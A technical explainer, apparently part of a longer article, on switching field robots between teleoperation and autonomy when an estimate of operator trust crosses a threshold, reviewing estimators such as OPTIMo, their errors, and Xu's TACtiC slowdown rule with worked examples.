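# Switching field robots between teleoperation and autonomy when estimated operator trust crosses a threshold

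## What trust-threshold switching is

Trust-threshold switching is a method for deciding who controls a robot that can do part of its work alone. The robot's software continually estimates how much the human operator trusts the robot. When that estimate crosses a set value, the software switches control between the robot and the operator, or offers to. The method has been proposed mainly for field robots, meaning drones, ground vehicles and boats that work outdoors in uncontrolled conditions. Researchers have built few complete systems and tested most of those in simulation.

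In a hypothetical example, a drone follows a coastline, using its camera to find the line between water and land. It is in autonomous mode, meaning that it chooses and carries out its own movements while an operator watches on a screen. Over wet sand, the software loses the waterline and the drone drifts inland. The operator steers it back to the shore and lets go of the stick. A minute later it drifts again, and she corrects it again. Each correction is an intervention, which is when an operator takes over or corrects a robot that was acting autonomously. After each one, the software lowers its estimate of her trust, first from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers set the threshold at 0.4, so a message now appears asking her to steer. She accepts, and the drone switches to teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot directly from a distance. This change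 in who controls the robot is a mode switch, a term that also covers a change in who plans the robot's path.

The coastline comes from a real project described in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016). Xu flew a camera drone along a shoreline and later wrote software that estimates an operator's trust while a robot works. When trust fell, Xu's robots slowed down and smoothed their steering instead of sending a message asking for help, so the operator had to notice the change and decide what to do.

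In this work, trust has the fairly narrow meaning that Lee and See give it in *Trust in automation*: the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable to failure. They separate this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot and still steer by hand because there is no time to engage it. A robot's sensors and controls register only behaviour, so its software has to infer trust from what the operator does.

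### The loop

The software repeatedly records what the operator does and how well the robot is performing, computes a trust estimate from these records, and compares the estimate with a threshold. If the estimate has crossed the threshold, the software changes the mode. Xu's program computed a new estimate every three seconds.

The threshold can be a fixed value of the estimate (a level threshold), such as the 0.4 in the coastline case, or the size of a recent rise or fall (a change threshold). With a change threshold, a quick drop from 0.9 to 0.7 could trigger a switch even though 0.7 is still fairly high. Once the operator is steering, there are no more interventions to count, so the evidence for switching back has to come from another source.

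In Xu's design the operator's commands always override the robot's, so she can take over whenever she likes. Researchers give two reasons for letting the software start a switch as well. Kizilkaya, She and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Mode-switching Framework for Teleoperation*, point out that leaving the decision to the operator gives her one more thing to control and adds to her mental load. Xu adds that operators who keep losing trust may stop delegating and steer everything by hand, and that a robot that reacts early might prevent this. Many designs therefore use mixed-initiative control, in which either the operator or the robot may start a mode switch.

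A wrong switch towards teleoperation gives the operator work that the robot was doing adequately, perhaps while her attention is elsewhere. People also need time to resume a task. In the air-traffic simulation in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, participants who had worked with more automation were about half a standard deviation slower to respond on returning to manual control than those who had worked with less, but no less accurate. Lee and See define disuse as rejecting automation that could do the job, and give the example of paper-mill operators who refused automated controllers.

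Wrongly switching towards autonomous mode, or staying in it too long, lets a failing machine keep operating. Lee and See call this kind of inappropriate reliance "misuse". They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in after its navigation system malfunctioned.

The *Royal Majesty* also shows a limit of the method. The ship's crew trusted the navigation system, so even a perfect trust estimate would have stayed high and triggered no switch. A trust threshold detects an operator's loss of confidence, not a robot's failure. Trust can also be lower without a clear drop in performance. In the search-and-rescue experiment of *When robots reshape teams*, mission commanders reported less trust in their team's navigator when the team included a robot, but the difference in victims found (an average of 4.21, against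 4.72 for all-human teams) was small enough to be chance.

### Why field robots raise the question

A factory robot can stay in one mode because its surroundings stay the same, but outdoors the advantages of each mode change during a single mission. Kizilkaya and colleagues list three difficulties with teleoperation: the operator perceives little of the scene, the link delays both images and commands, and the hand controls offer fewer movements than the task may need. When the link degrades, autonomy becomes more attractive regardless of how much the operator trusts the robot.

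Unfamiliar terrain favours teleoperation, because a person may recognise soft ground or a passable gap that the software misjudges. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on ground robots in rough terrain, describes how trust erodes and operators override the robot when their judgement of the ground conflicts with the robot's constraints. Monotony and fatigue on long missions make a watching operator slower to notice trouble.

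The number of vehicles also matters. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites simulated surveillance missions in which one operator controlled four vehicles. Workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered most when the operator had to communicate. An operator with four vehicles cannot teleoperate them all, and a robot that hands over control too readily takes her attention away from the others.

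There is some evidence that switching between modes improves performance. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes an experiment in which operators could change modes whenever they chose. In autonomous mode they clicked on a destination and the robot drove there; in teleoperation they drove it with a joypad. In various circumstances, this arrangement outperformed both pure teleoperation and pure autonomy. No software estimated the operators' trust, so the result does not show whether trust is a good signal for switching.

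### Four responses to a crossed threshold

Designers have four broad options for what a system does when estimated trust crosses a threshold, and not all of them involve a handover. Systems with similar descriptions often use different options.

The bluntest form of switching is a forced handover, in which the software changes the mode and the operator has no say. Kizilkaya and colleagues come close to this. They trained a program, on data recorded at a real teleoperation testbed, to switch between autonomous mode and teleoperation by itself. The switch transfers control of the task, but the program bases it on what it recognizes as the operator's intention, not on trust. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) does use trust. The robot's planner keeps to safe routes and avoids shorter, riskier paths between obstacles. When the operator's trust is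 high and the operator is not overloaded, the system activates human path planning so that the robot can take the shorter way. High trust therefore moves the planning from the robot to the human, which may be surprising. The paper's worked example is a computer simulation.

A request leaves the decision with the operator, as in the coastline case. It can require consent, so that nothing changes until she agrees, or allow a veto, so that the change goes ahead unless she objects. The difference is large for an operator watching several screens, because if she misses the message under a veto rule, she is put in charge of a drone without having agreed to it. A weaker form of request only prompts the operator to reconsider. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* reports an online experiment in which participants inspected a road for potholes with a simulated drone, either checking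 the images themselves or leaving the job to the drone. Four of the five groups received a visual, audio, verbal or human-like cue meant to correct their level of trust, but participants still chose which method to use.

The robot can also change its behaviour while keeping control. Xu's robot did this when its estimate of the operator's trust had recently fallen by more than a threshold fitted to that operator. It slowed down and damped its steering, partly to steady itself and partly to look hesitant, so that the operator might step in. It kept control unless the operator did so. In the studies, 46 people worked with a simulated drone and 12 with a self-driving vehicle in the field.

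Gradual sharing adjusts the balance of control continuously instead of switching at a threshold. In the simplest version, the robot's movement is a weighted average of the operator's and the software's commands, and the operator's weight grows as the trust estimate falls. *Tele-Traversability* places such shared control between safeguarded teleoperation, where the person steers and the software enforces safety limits, and supervised autonomy. Sharing avoids an abrupt handover, but an operator who pushes the stick left and sees the robot turn only half as far may trust it less, which lowers the estimate further.

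### Trust weighed against self-confidence

A threshold on trust alone leaves out operators' self-confidence, meaning their belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. In classic papers from 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurization plant, which they could control manually or leave to automatic controllers. Lee and Moray concluded that operators weigh their trust in the automation against their self-confidence, and tend to choose automatic control when trust is greater and manual control when self-confidence is greater.

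*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the doctoral dissertation from this work, describes four experiments in which operators rated their trust and self-confidence as they worked. A statistical model that used both ratings over time and each person's standing bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The pattern held in a further experiment with different faults. Lee also found that a fault continued to affect trust over several later trials, and that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. Real operators made every switch themselves, but in a simulated plant with no robot and no unreliable link.

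In Lee and Moray's account, an operator's choice of mode depends on the gap between trust in the automation and self-confidence. If this carries over to field robots, a fixed trust threshold will misjudge some people, and most robots estimate only one of the two quantities. With a threshold of 0.5, the software leaves a drone in autonomous mode when an expert pilot has trust of 0.6 and self-confidence of 0.9, even though the pilot would rather steer. It also gives control to a novice with trust of 0.4 and self-confidence of 0.2, who would rather leave the drone in autonomous mode. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models the choice as a series of linked decisions in which a preference for one mode builds up over time. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) adds task difficulty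 as a factor.

In a recent NASA-funded study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined the same question for drones and got a different answer about self-confidence. Their paper, *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, covers arrangements in which a few operators manage many aircraft. They recruited 10 people who either held a US licence for small drones or had at least 10 hours' experience; average experience was about 270 hours. The participants watched videos of simulated package deliveries over a suburb of Waco, Texas, once with 6 drones and once with 12. Each delivery had five subtasks: pre-departure planning, route planning, departure and flight, delivery, and return. After each video, the participants rated who should do that subtask, on a scale from 0 (manual only) to 100 (automation only), as well as their workload, trust and self-confidence.

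Participants tended to prefer automation in every subtask, with average ratings ranging from 66 for delivery to 84 for departure and flight. Higher trust was associated with a stronger preference for automation in three subtasks: departure and flight (p = .001), return (p = .012) and delivery (p = .038). Neither workload nor self-confidence predicted the preference in any subtask. Zhang and colleagues suggest that trust mattered more in these three subtasks because they are time-sensitive and mistakes in the air have worse consequences than mistakes in planning.

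The result for trust is reasonably firm for departure and flight, where the three ratings together explained about 45% of the variance, but weak for delivery, where the overall model was not statistically significant. The null results deserve much less weight. The models' reported statistical power ranged from 0.11 to 0.67, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of self-confidence. Each regression also treated 20 data points from 10 people, two per person, as independent. Doubling the number of drones did not reliably raise workload (8.81 against 10.26, p = .061), perhaps because 6 was already too many, and one participant put the limit at four.

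Nobody in the study flew a drone or took one over, so the ratings show what experts say they would prefer, not what they do when a drone drifts off course. Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the operator or the automation should decide the allocation, a question that earlier work on manual and automatic control had mostly left aside. The experts were evenly split on pre-departure planning, with an average of 51.5, but their average for the return flight was 89.6, close to the automatic end of the scale. Experienced operators may therefore be much more willing to let software decide who does what in one phase of a mission than in another.

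## Estimating the operator's trust while the robot works

Zhang and colleagues asked for trust ratings after each video, but an operator supervising a moving robot cannot stop every few seconds to fill in a scale. OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), which Xu developed with Gregory Dudek at McGill University, is one of the few estimators that can track a field robot operator's trust during the work. It estimates trust but does not itself switch the robot between teleoperation and autonomy.

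The data for training and testing the model came from 21 robotics researchers, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, forest paths, coastlines and the edges of a fjord. Each session lasted about a minute. Participants took over the steering by pushing a stick on a gamepad and returned it to the drone by releasing the stick. They made every mode switch themselves, and the software only recorded what they did.

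### What the model takes in

Some earlier models calculated how much trust a robot deserved, based on its performance. Others collected evidence of how much trust the person actually had. OPTIMo combines these approaches by using the robot's performance to predict trust and the operator's reactions to correct the prediction. It works with six quantities, where k is the number of the current time step:

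| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| tₖ | The operator's trust | 0 to 1, never observed directly |
| pₖ | The robot's performance: the share of camera frames in which it found a boundary and produced a steering command | 0 to 1 |
| iₖ | Whether the operator intervened at any point in the step | 0 or 1 |
| eₖ | Whether the task changed, for example from following a road to following a coast | 0 or 1 |
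| cₖ | A button press reporting that trust had risen, stayed the same or fallen | +1, 0, −1 or blank |
| fₖ | A rating of trust on a questionnaire | 0 to 1 or blank |

(The thesis in one place defines pₖ as the share of frames with a failure, but its formulas and worked examples treat 1 as perfect performance.)

Performance and interventions are available in every three-second time step. Button presses are less frequent, although the gamepad vibrated every 5 to 10 seconds to encourage one. Participants gave a rating only once per session, in the pause at the end.

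### How the estimate moves from one step to the next

Trust is a hidden state in OPTIMo, which the software has to infer from other quantities. The model therefore divides the trust scale from 0 to 1 into 300 narrow bands and stores the probability that the operator's trust lies in each one, rather than storing a single number. If nearly all the probability is around 0.2, the operator probably distrusts the robot, but if it is spread thinly across the whole scale, there is too little evidence to tell. All bands start equally likely because participants found it hard to rate a robot they had never worked with.

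Every three seconds, the software first predicts where trust has moved, using only the robot's performance:

μₖ = tₖ₋₁ + b + w·pₖ + d·(pₖ − pₖ₋₁)

Here μₖ is the expected trust in the current step and tₖ₋₁ is the trust in the previous one, while pₖ and pₖ₋₁ are the robot's performance in those steps. The software fits the other three numbers to each operator: b is a drift in trust that occurs whatever the robot does, w is the weight of current performance, and d is the weight of a change in performance. Because real trust may differ from μₖ, the model predicts a bell curve of trust values around μₖ, with a standard deviation of 0.005 and cut-offs at 0 and 1.

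For one participant, the fitted values were b = −0.0089, w = 0.0153 and d = 0.0029. While the robot performs perfectly, this person's expected trust rises by 0.0064 per step. It falls by 0.0118 in the first step of a complete failure and by 0.0089 in each further step of the failure. Trust therefore falls almost 40% faster than it rises, and Xu noticed similar attitudes in many other participants. Because the steps are small, the robot would have to fail completely for about 100 seconds to lower this person's expected trust from 0.7 to 0.4 if performance were the only evidence.

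The operator's reactions can change the estimate much faster. For each combination of previous and current trust, the software multiplies the predicted probability by the probability that a person in that state would have reacted as the operator did. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. A rating makes trust levels close to it more likely, with an assumed error of 0.1. A "trust gained" press makes it more likely that trust has just risen. The model also allows for mistaken presses, because people in pilot runs often hit "gained" or "lost" by accident when the gamepad prompted them.

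The evidence can conflict, for example when the robot keeps losing the boundary while an inattentive operator keeps pressing "trust gained". The probabilities can then form two peaks, one at low trust and one at high trust, and the most probable trust value may jump from one end of the scale to the other between steps. Xu therefore recommends following the average of the distribution, which moves more smoothly. Other software uses this average as the trust estimate.

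Each operator needs a separately trained model. Starting from random weights, the software estimates the most likely course of the person's trust, adjusts the weights to fit that course and the recorded reactions, and repeats both steps until the weights settle. Each participant's first five sessions supplied the training data. A new operator would have to work with the robot for several minutes, pressing buttons and giving ratings, before the estimate became usable.

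### How accurate OPTIMo is

Xu tested each trained copy on the same person's last five sessions, calculating the root-mean-square error between the predicted ratings and the ratings the person gave at the end of each session. The 3-second version of OPTIMo had an error of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an estimate of 0.45 or 0.75 would not be unusual for a person who reported a trust of 0.6. A version with 150-second time steps, long enough to cover a whole session, had an error of 0.12 but is far too slow to trigger a switch in the middle of a task.

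The study compared these results with three other ways of tracking trust. The oldest, a regression model from Lee and Moray's work on the simulated pasteurization plant, calculates trust as a weighted sum of the automation's performance and failures in the current and previous time steps. A second regression model, from earlier in the McGill project, predicts how much trust changes over a session and adds the operator's interventions to the sum.

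The third method comes from search-and-rescue experiments by Desai and Yanco, in which operators regularly pressed a button to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Desai's cumulative measure is the running total of these reports, with a rise scored as +1, a fall as −1 and no change as 0.

| Estimator | Fitted to | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, session-wide | Each person | 0.12 |
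| Lee and Moray's regression, with outside performance data | All participants together | 0.14 |
| OPTIMo, 3-second steps | Each person | 0.16 |
| Earlier McGill regression | All participants together | 0.19 |
| Lee and Moray's regression, with outside performance data | Each person | 0.27 |
| Lee and Moray's regression, robot's own data only | Each person | 0.32 |
| Earlier McGill regression, with outside performance data | Each person | 0.36 |
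| Earlier McGill regression, robot's own data only | Each person | 0.76 |

The pooled version of Lee and Moray's regression did slightly better than the 3-second version of OPTIMo, but it had the advantage of a record of how often the boundary had left the drone's view completely, which a robot in the field usually cannot obtain. Both regressions became much worse when fitted to individuals, probably because each person supplied only five ratings. OPTIMo can also learn from the interventions and button presses between ratings.

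Desai's running total has no upper or lower limit, so it has no comparable error. The study instead tested whether the total rose and fell with each person's ratings. By a lenient statistical standard, it did for 8 of the 21 participants, compared with 7 for each version of OPTIMo. Adding up button presses therefore tracked whether trust was rising or falling about as well as OPTIMo did, but with five ratings per person, this is a weak test of either method.

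The error of 0.16 was also measured under limited conditions. The 3-second version produces about 20 estimates in a one-minute session, but only the last can be checked against a rating. The model still received button presses during the test sessions, so the error might be larger for an operator who is too busy to press anything. The participants were roboticists, whose judgments of a robot may be unusually predictable, although a later study with a broader group found a similar error of 0.14.

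### What an intervention reveals

Interventions are convenient evidence of trust because they require no extra effort from the operator. Among the 21 participants, those who intervened more in a session tended to report lower trust at the end of it. The robot's record of its own failures had a much weaker relationship with the trust ratings (p = 0.08). But people take over for many reasons, and the correct trust estimate depends on the reason.

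Suppose first that the operator has lost trust. For the participant with the fitted values above, OPTIMo calculates the probability of an intervention from this score:

score = 131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9,887 × change in trust + 83.8 × eₖ

The model converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), which is close to 0 for large negative scores and close to 1 for large positive ones. If the task does not change, the probability of an intervention is 99.6% with trust steady at 0.8 and practically zero with trust steady at 0.9. So when this person takes over for no external reason, the software infers that trust is below about 0.84 or has just fallen. A threshold of 0.5 on the trust level would leave the robot in autonomous mode long after this person had started correcting it.

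The weight on changes in trust is also very large, so a fall of just 0.004 within one step makes an intervention almost certain, even when trust is close to 1. For this person, an intervention is therefore better evidence of a recent drop in trust than of low trust.

The operator may instead have a new task in mind, such as leaving a road to follow a coastline. In that case eₖ is 1, and the model predicts an intervention even from someone with complete and steady trust. The intervention therefore carries almost no information about trust, and the estimate hardly changes. This worked in the experiments because the software had a list of where the targets would change. A field robot has no such list, so unless the operator announces each new target, the software would treat a change of plan as a loss of trust.

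OPTIMo has no variable for an operator who simply wants to help. In another experiment, Xu had 30 people supervise a simulated drone along rural roads and made its road tracking fail for 10 seconds at a time. On average, trust fell after failures on straight stretches but rose slightly after failures at junctions, where the change did not differ significantly from that in sessions without faults. The participants knew beforehand that the drone could not choose between roads, so they apparently did not blame it for getting lost at junctions. Steering it through the turn was part of their job, and software that treated this help as distrust would have wrongly lowered its estimate of trust.

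Teaching raises the same problem, because the robots in this project learned from corrections. In a later study, most of one participant's interventions served to train the robot to follow each new boundary. Some people also like to steer, and OPTIMo can partly account for this because the first number in the score (131.2 in this example) differs from person to person.

Even a perfect record of interventions may not be enough to determine the operator's trust. The 21 participants flew every route twice. They intervened about as often the second time as the first (p = 0.14), but their trust ratings clearly differed between the two flights. This is one reason the model carries its estimate forward from step to step instead of computing it afresh from recent interventions.

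### Measuring trust by who does the driving

Software can measure how much of the work the operator leaves to the robot, without interpreting each intervention. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) did this in an online experiment with 155 people, reported in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. Their measure, control proportion, is the number of actions by the robot minus the number by the person, divided by the total. If the robot takes 30 actions and the person takes 10, the result is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the robot did everything, and −1 means that the person did. Because the measure counts only actions, time that someone spends thinking before touching the controls doesn't affect it.

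Participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with obstacles, debris that could knock it off course, and craters that ended the task. They decided when to switch between teleoperation and autonomous mode. Before some tasks, the screen showed the robot's confidence that it would reach the goal, in five grades from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw grades based on 100 simulated runs of the task, while others saw random grades.

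People drove more of the route themselves when the grade was "bad" or "very bad", and left more to the robot when the grade was "fair" or better. They tended to do this even when the grade was inaccurate. Accurate reports reduced the number of failed tasks compared with no reports, but participants' stated trust hardly changed. They rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher with accurate reports than without them, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). The ratings could change, since people who worked with a better-driving robot rated it about one standard deviation higher.

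This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. A person can trust a robot as much as before and still take over for one difficult stretch after reading a warning. The payment scheme may also have influenced the driving. Operators began each task with a bonus of 5 points and lost 0.1 points for every move by hand and all 5 for falling into a crater, so even someone with little trust in the robot had a reason to let it drive across easy ground.

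Using control proportion to trigger mode switches would also create a problem, because Conlon and colleagues designed the measure for situations in which the person is free to change modes. Once software forces handovers, the measure partly reflects the software's decisions. After handing over control, a robot would record many human moves and calculate low trust from them, which would seem to confirm that the switch was right.

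### Predicting trust from the robot's performance

Other estimators avoid these ambiguities by predicting trust from the robot's performance rather than from the operator's behaviour. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, built one from the responses of 51 people who supervised a simulated search. A formation of robots looked for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres wide. While solving subtraction problems, the supervisor could spread the formation out to search faster or draw it together to detect survivors more reliably. The robots stayed in autonomous mode throughout, so supervisors who intervened changed the formation's width but did not take over the steering.

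The core of the model is a linear equation:

T(next) = A·T(now) + B·P(now) + G

T is trust as a percentage. P is the robots' performance, measured by comparing their recent rate of finding survivors with their longer-term rate. A determines how much of the current trust carries over, B is the weight given to performance, and G is a constant that raises or lowers trust. The linear model is "switched" because A, B and G take one set of values when recent performance is worse than expected and another when it is as good or better. This lets trust fall quickly and recover slowly, or the reverse. Other sets of values apply when trust is near 0% or 100%, to keep it within the scale.

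The model also uses event-triggered sampling, in which the software records a new value, such as the number of survivors found, only when it differs enough from the last recorded value. This reduces the data sent over a poor connection. The "event" is the change in value, not a mode switch.

Participants reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. After fitting the equation to each person, Williams and colleagues sorted people into three clusters:

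- About 59% were "ambivalent", with trust that carried over to a similar extent after good and bad performance.
- About 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it.
- About 8%, or roughly four people, were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern.

With clusters, a system could identify a new operator's type and use a ready-made model, instead of training one from scratch for each operator as OPTIMo requires. On the second session, which was not used for training, all three cluster models had a lower maximum error than a single model for everybody. The pessimistic and optimistic models also had a lower maximum error than the individual models. Williams and colleagues attribute this to people behaving differently in the two sessions, so that a model fitted closely to one person's first session did badly on the second.

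This comparison calls for caution because the largest error among four people will tend to be smaller than the largest error among 51, even if the model is no better. The researchers also needed a fully fitted model of each person before they could assign that person to a cluster, and a robot meeting a new operator would not have such a model. In the pessimistic cluster, the fitted weight on performance is negative, which is puzzling because, by itself, it would mean that finding survivors faster lowers trust. The rate of finding survivors may therefore be an incomplete measure of what these people were judging.

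This model calculates interventions from trust, whereas OPTIMo uses them as evidence of trust. If a supervisor loses confidence for a reason that is not reflected in the survivor count, nothing in the equation corrects the estimate. Running the estimator on board and letting it influence the robots is planned for future work.

In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) also estimate trust from performance, in this case that of a robot arm moving tiles. A person first demonstrates the task by guiding the arm by hand. From these demonstrations, the software learns to score each movement between −1 and 1, and a fitted cut-off separates successes from failures. The trust estimate is based on the accumulated weight of successes and failures, and becomes more stable as the record grows.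 In the simplest version, with equal weights, one new failure after 3 successes in 4 attempts lowers the estimate from 0.75 to 0.6, but after 30 successes in 40 it lowers the estimate only to 0.73.

This method updates its trust estimate at each of the 20 steps in a task, and people report their trust after the task ends. As with OPTIMo, there are many more estimates than ratings to check them against. The framework does not yet change what the robot does.

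### Physiological signals

Physiological signals can be recorded even when an operator is only watching the screen and not intervening. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, tested whether such signals can be used to estimate trust. Twelve people worked with a simulated system that classified satellite data as showing troop movements or not. They could review each classification and agree or disagree with it, but the task involved no robot or switching between control modes. Six types of sensor recorded their heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, electrical brain activity and blood oxygen in the brain. The task paused every 45 seconds for a trust rating, which produced 2,304 ratings in total over four sessions per person.

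The researchers calculated 680 measurements from the sensors, on-screen behaviour and background questionnaires. An automatic procedure then selected an average of about 320 of them for a linear regression. On trials left out of the training data, the model accounted for 64% of the variation in the ratings (Q² = 0.64), with a root-mean-square error of 0.13. These figures imply that always guessing the average rating would have given an error of about 0.21, so the model's error was roughly 40% lower.

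The left-out trials came from the same 12 people whose other trials had trained the model. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that predictions get worse for a person who is entirely absent from the training data, but they do not report by how much. The Q² of 0.64 therefore does not apply to a new operator. Accuracy also varied between people, with errors from 0.07 to 0.21 in one test. The model did worst on the people whose trust swung most sharply, and their trust would cross a threshold most often.

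The researchers recognize that a helmet of brain sensors, a chest band, finger electrodes and special glasses would be a lot to wear on a field mission. They did all their calculations after the experiment and suggest that a live system might work with one or two sensors. On-screen behaviour may provide some of the information with less equipment. The selection procedure kept 11 of the 16 behavioural measures but only 35 of the 125 from electrical brain activity, although the number kept does not show how much each one contributed.

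### What the errors mean for a threshold

With a level threshold, an error in the trust estimate can trigger a switch by mistake. Suppose a system switches to teleoperation when the estimate falls below 0.4, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.16, as for the 3-second version of OPTIMo. If the operator's real trust is 0.5, the estimate has about a 27% chance of falling below the threshold, and if it is 0.6, the chance is still about 11%. Waiting a few more seconds may not help, because an estimate that is too low now will probably still be too low in the next step.

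A change threshold depends on how accurately the software estimates changes in trust, even if the estimated level is off. If an operator's trust drops from 0.9 to 0.7 while the estimate drops from 0.75 to 0.55, the estimate is 0.15 too low both times, but the change of 0.2 is correct. If trust instead stays at 0.7 while the estimate fluctuates between 0.65 and 0.75, the estimate is never off by more than 0.05, but the software registers rises and falls of 0.1 that never happened.

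The general relationship is:

error in the change = σ × √(2 × (1 − r))

In this formula, σ is the typical error in the level, and r is the correlation between the errors at the two moments that the software compares. With σ at 0.16, the error in the change is 0.23 if the errors are unrelated (r = 0), but only 0.02 if they are nearly identical (r = 0.99). None of these studies reports r, so OPTIMo's error of 0.16 in the level does not show whether its estimates of change are accurate enough to detect a typical step of 0.0064.

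The closest available measurement comes from the earlier McGill regression. It predicted how much trust would change over a session of less than a minute, with an error of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, for people whose data was not used to train it. Xu calculates that 95% of such predictions would fall within 0.37 of the true change. However, the regression is simpler than OPTIMo, and a session is much longer than the few seconds in which a robot might need to react.

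For OPTIMo, the nearest equivalent is its accuracy in predicting the button presses that report a change in trust. It was right 70% of the time for the participant in the worked example. Xu compares such results with the 33% expected from random guessing among three buttons, but participants were told to press "unchanged" by default, so a program that always predicted "unchanged" might also score well above 33%. Anyone using a change threshold would need to test the estimator directly on changes in trust, over the same number of seconds that the threshold covers.

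## How the thresholds are set

The designer must choose how low the trust estimate must fall (a level threshold), or how much it must change (a change threshold), before the robot reacts. The same operator can trigger one threshold without triggering the other. A quick drop from high trust may trigger only the change threshold. An operator whose estimated trust starts at 0.3 and stays there triggers only a level threshold, such as one set at 0.4.

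Using one trust-level threshold for all users assumes that a trust of 0.6 means roughly the same thing for each of them. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, avoided this assumption by fitting separate thresholds to each person. Sixteen people drove a simulated self-driving car through a city, turning the automation on or off whenever they liked. At some intersections the simulation paused so that they could rate their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload. The model assumes that a driver uses the automation when trust is above one threshold, perceived risk is below a second, or workload is above a third. A search program then looked for the three thresholds that best reproduced each driver's choices.

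About eight minutes of driving can supply enough data to fit the model. Most drivers' choices depended on trust, perceived risk or both. Workload mattered for only one person, possibly because the drivers had no second task. A driver who responds mainly to perceived risk may have no trust level at which the robot should switch. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted and checked each model on data from the same drive, so the thresholds describe choices the driver has already made and may not predict later ones.

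### The trust-shift signal in TACtiC

Xu's robots use thresholds on the change in OPTIMo's trust estimate. After a loss of trust, they slow down but keep control. The program that makes them do this is called Trust-Aware Conservative Control (TACtiC), and real operators took part in both of its trials.

The focus on recent changes comes partly from psychology. According to the peak-end rule, people judge an experience mainly by its most extreme moment and its end. Under the availability heuristic, they give more weight to events that come to mind easily, which are often recent. Xu adds that old successes lose relevance when the task changes, since a drone that followed a coastline well may still struggle to follow a road.

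TACtiC therefore calculates a "trust shift" every three seconds. In the formula below, t̂ₖ is the latest trust estimate, t̂ₖ₋₁ is the one before it, and δₖ is the trust shift:

- If t̂ₖ is higher than t̂ₖ₋₁, then δₖ = t̂ₖ − the lowest of the previous five estimates.
- If t̂ₖ is lower than t̂ₖ₋₁, then δₖ = t̂ₖ − the highest of the previous five estimates.
- If t̂ₖ equals t̂ₖ₋₁, then δₖ = δₖ₋₁.

Five estimates at three-second intervals cover 15 seconds. Xu chose this length because it matched the average time between interventions in the earlier study of 21 roboticists, and notes that other tasks may need a different one. The software compares the latest estimate with a recent high or low, not just the previous estimate, so it can measure a fall that takes several steps, even if a small rise interrupts it.

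The software compares the trust shift with two thresholds, a negative one for losses and a positive one for gains:

1. If the trust shift is below the loss threshold, the robot enters a "conservative state".
2. If the trust shift is above the gain threshold, the robot leaves that state.
3. Otherwise, the robot stays in whichever state it is in.

In the conservative state, the robot travels at 80% of its normal speed in the mild version of TACtiC and at 60% in the strong version. It also replaces each steering command with a weighted average:

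smoothed command = a × previous smoothed command + (1 − a) × new command

The weight a is e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the time between commands and τ is 0.5 seconds in the mild version and 1 second in the strong one. At ten commands per second, a new command gets a weight of about 18% in the mild version and 10% in the strong one. One jerky command therefore has little effect, but the robot also takes longer to follow a real bend.

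### A worked example

The following example does not use Xu's data. Suppose the loss threshold is −0.08, the gain threshold is +0.05, and the software compares each new estimate with up to five earlier ones.

| Time | Trust estimate | Compared with | Trust shift | Conservative state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.70 | – | – | Off |
| 3 s | 0.72 | Recent low of 0.70 | +0.02 | Off |
| 6 s | 0.71 | Recent high of 0.72 | −0.01 | Off |
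| 9 s | 0.66 | Recent high of 0.72 | −0.06 | Off |
| 12 s | 0.60 | Recent high of 0.72 | −0.12 | On |
| 15 s | 0.61 | Recent low of 0.60 | +0.01 | On |
| 18 s | 0.66 | Recent low of 0.60 | +0.06 | Off |

The robot slows down when the trust estimate falls to 0.60 and returns to normal speed when the estimate climbs back to 0.66. The estimate is then 0.06 above its lowest value but still below its starting value. A level threshold of 0.4 would have had no effect in this sequence.

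The rule can miss a slow decline. If the estimate falls by 0.01 per step, it is never more than 0.05 below its highest value in the window, so the trust shift stays at −0.05. With a loss threshold of −0.08, the robot never reacts. Starting from 0.70, the estimate would drop below a level threshold of 0.4 after about a minute and a half. The rule misses any steady fall of up to 0.016 per step, which could lower the estimate from 0.90 to 0.26 in two minutes.

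Slow recoveries cause a similar problem. If trust drops sharply and then rises by 0.005 per step, the trust shift never exceeds +0.025, and the robot stays slow even after trust has fully recovered. This could happen with supervisors like the "pessimistic" third in the study by Williams and colleagues, since that group lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. A designer could guard against both problems by adding backup thresholds on the trust level itself, so that a very low estimate always triggers the conservative state and a high one always ends it.

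### Fitting the thresholds to each operator

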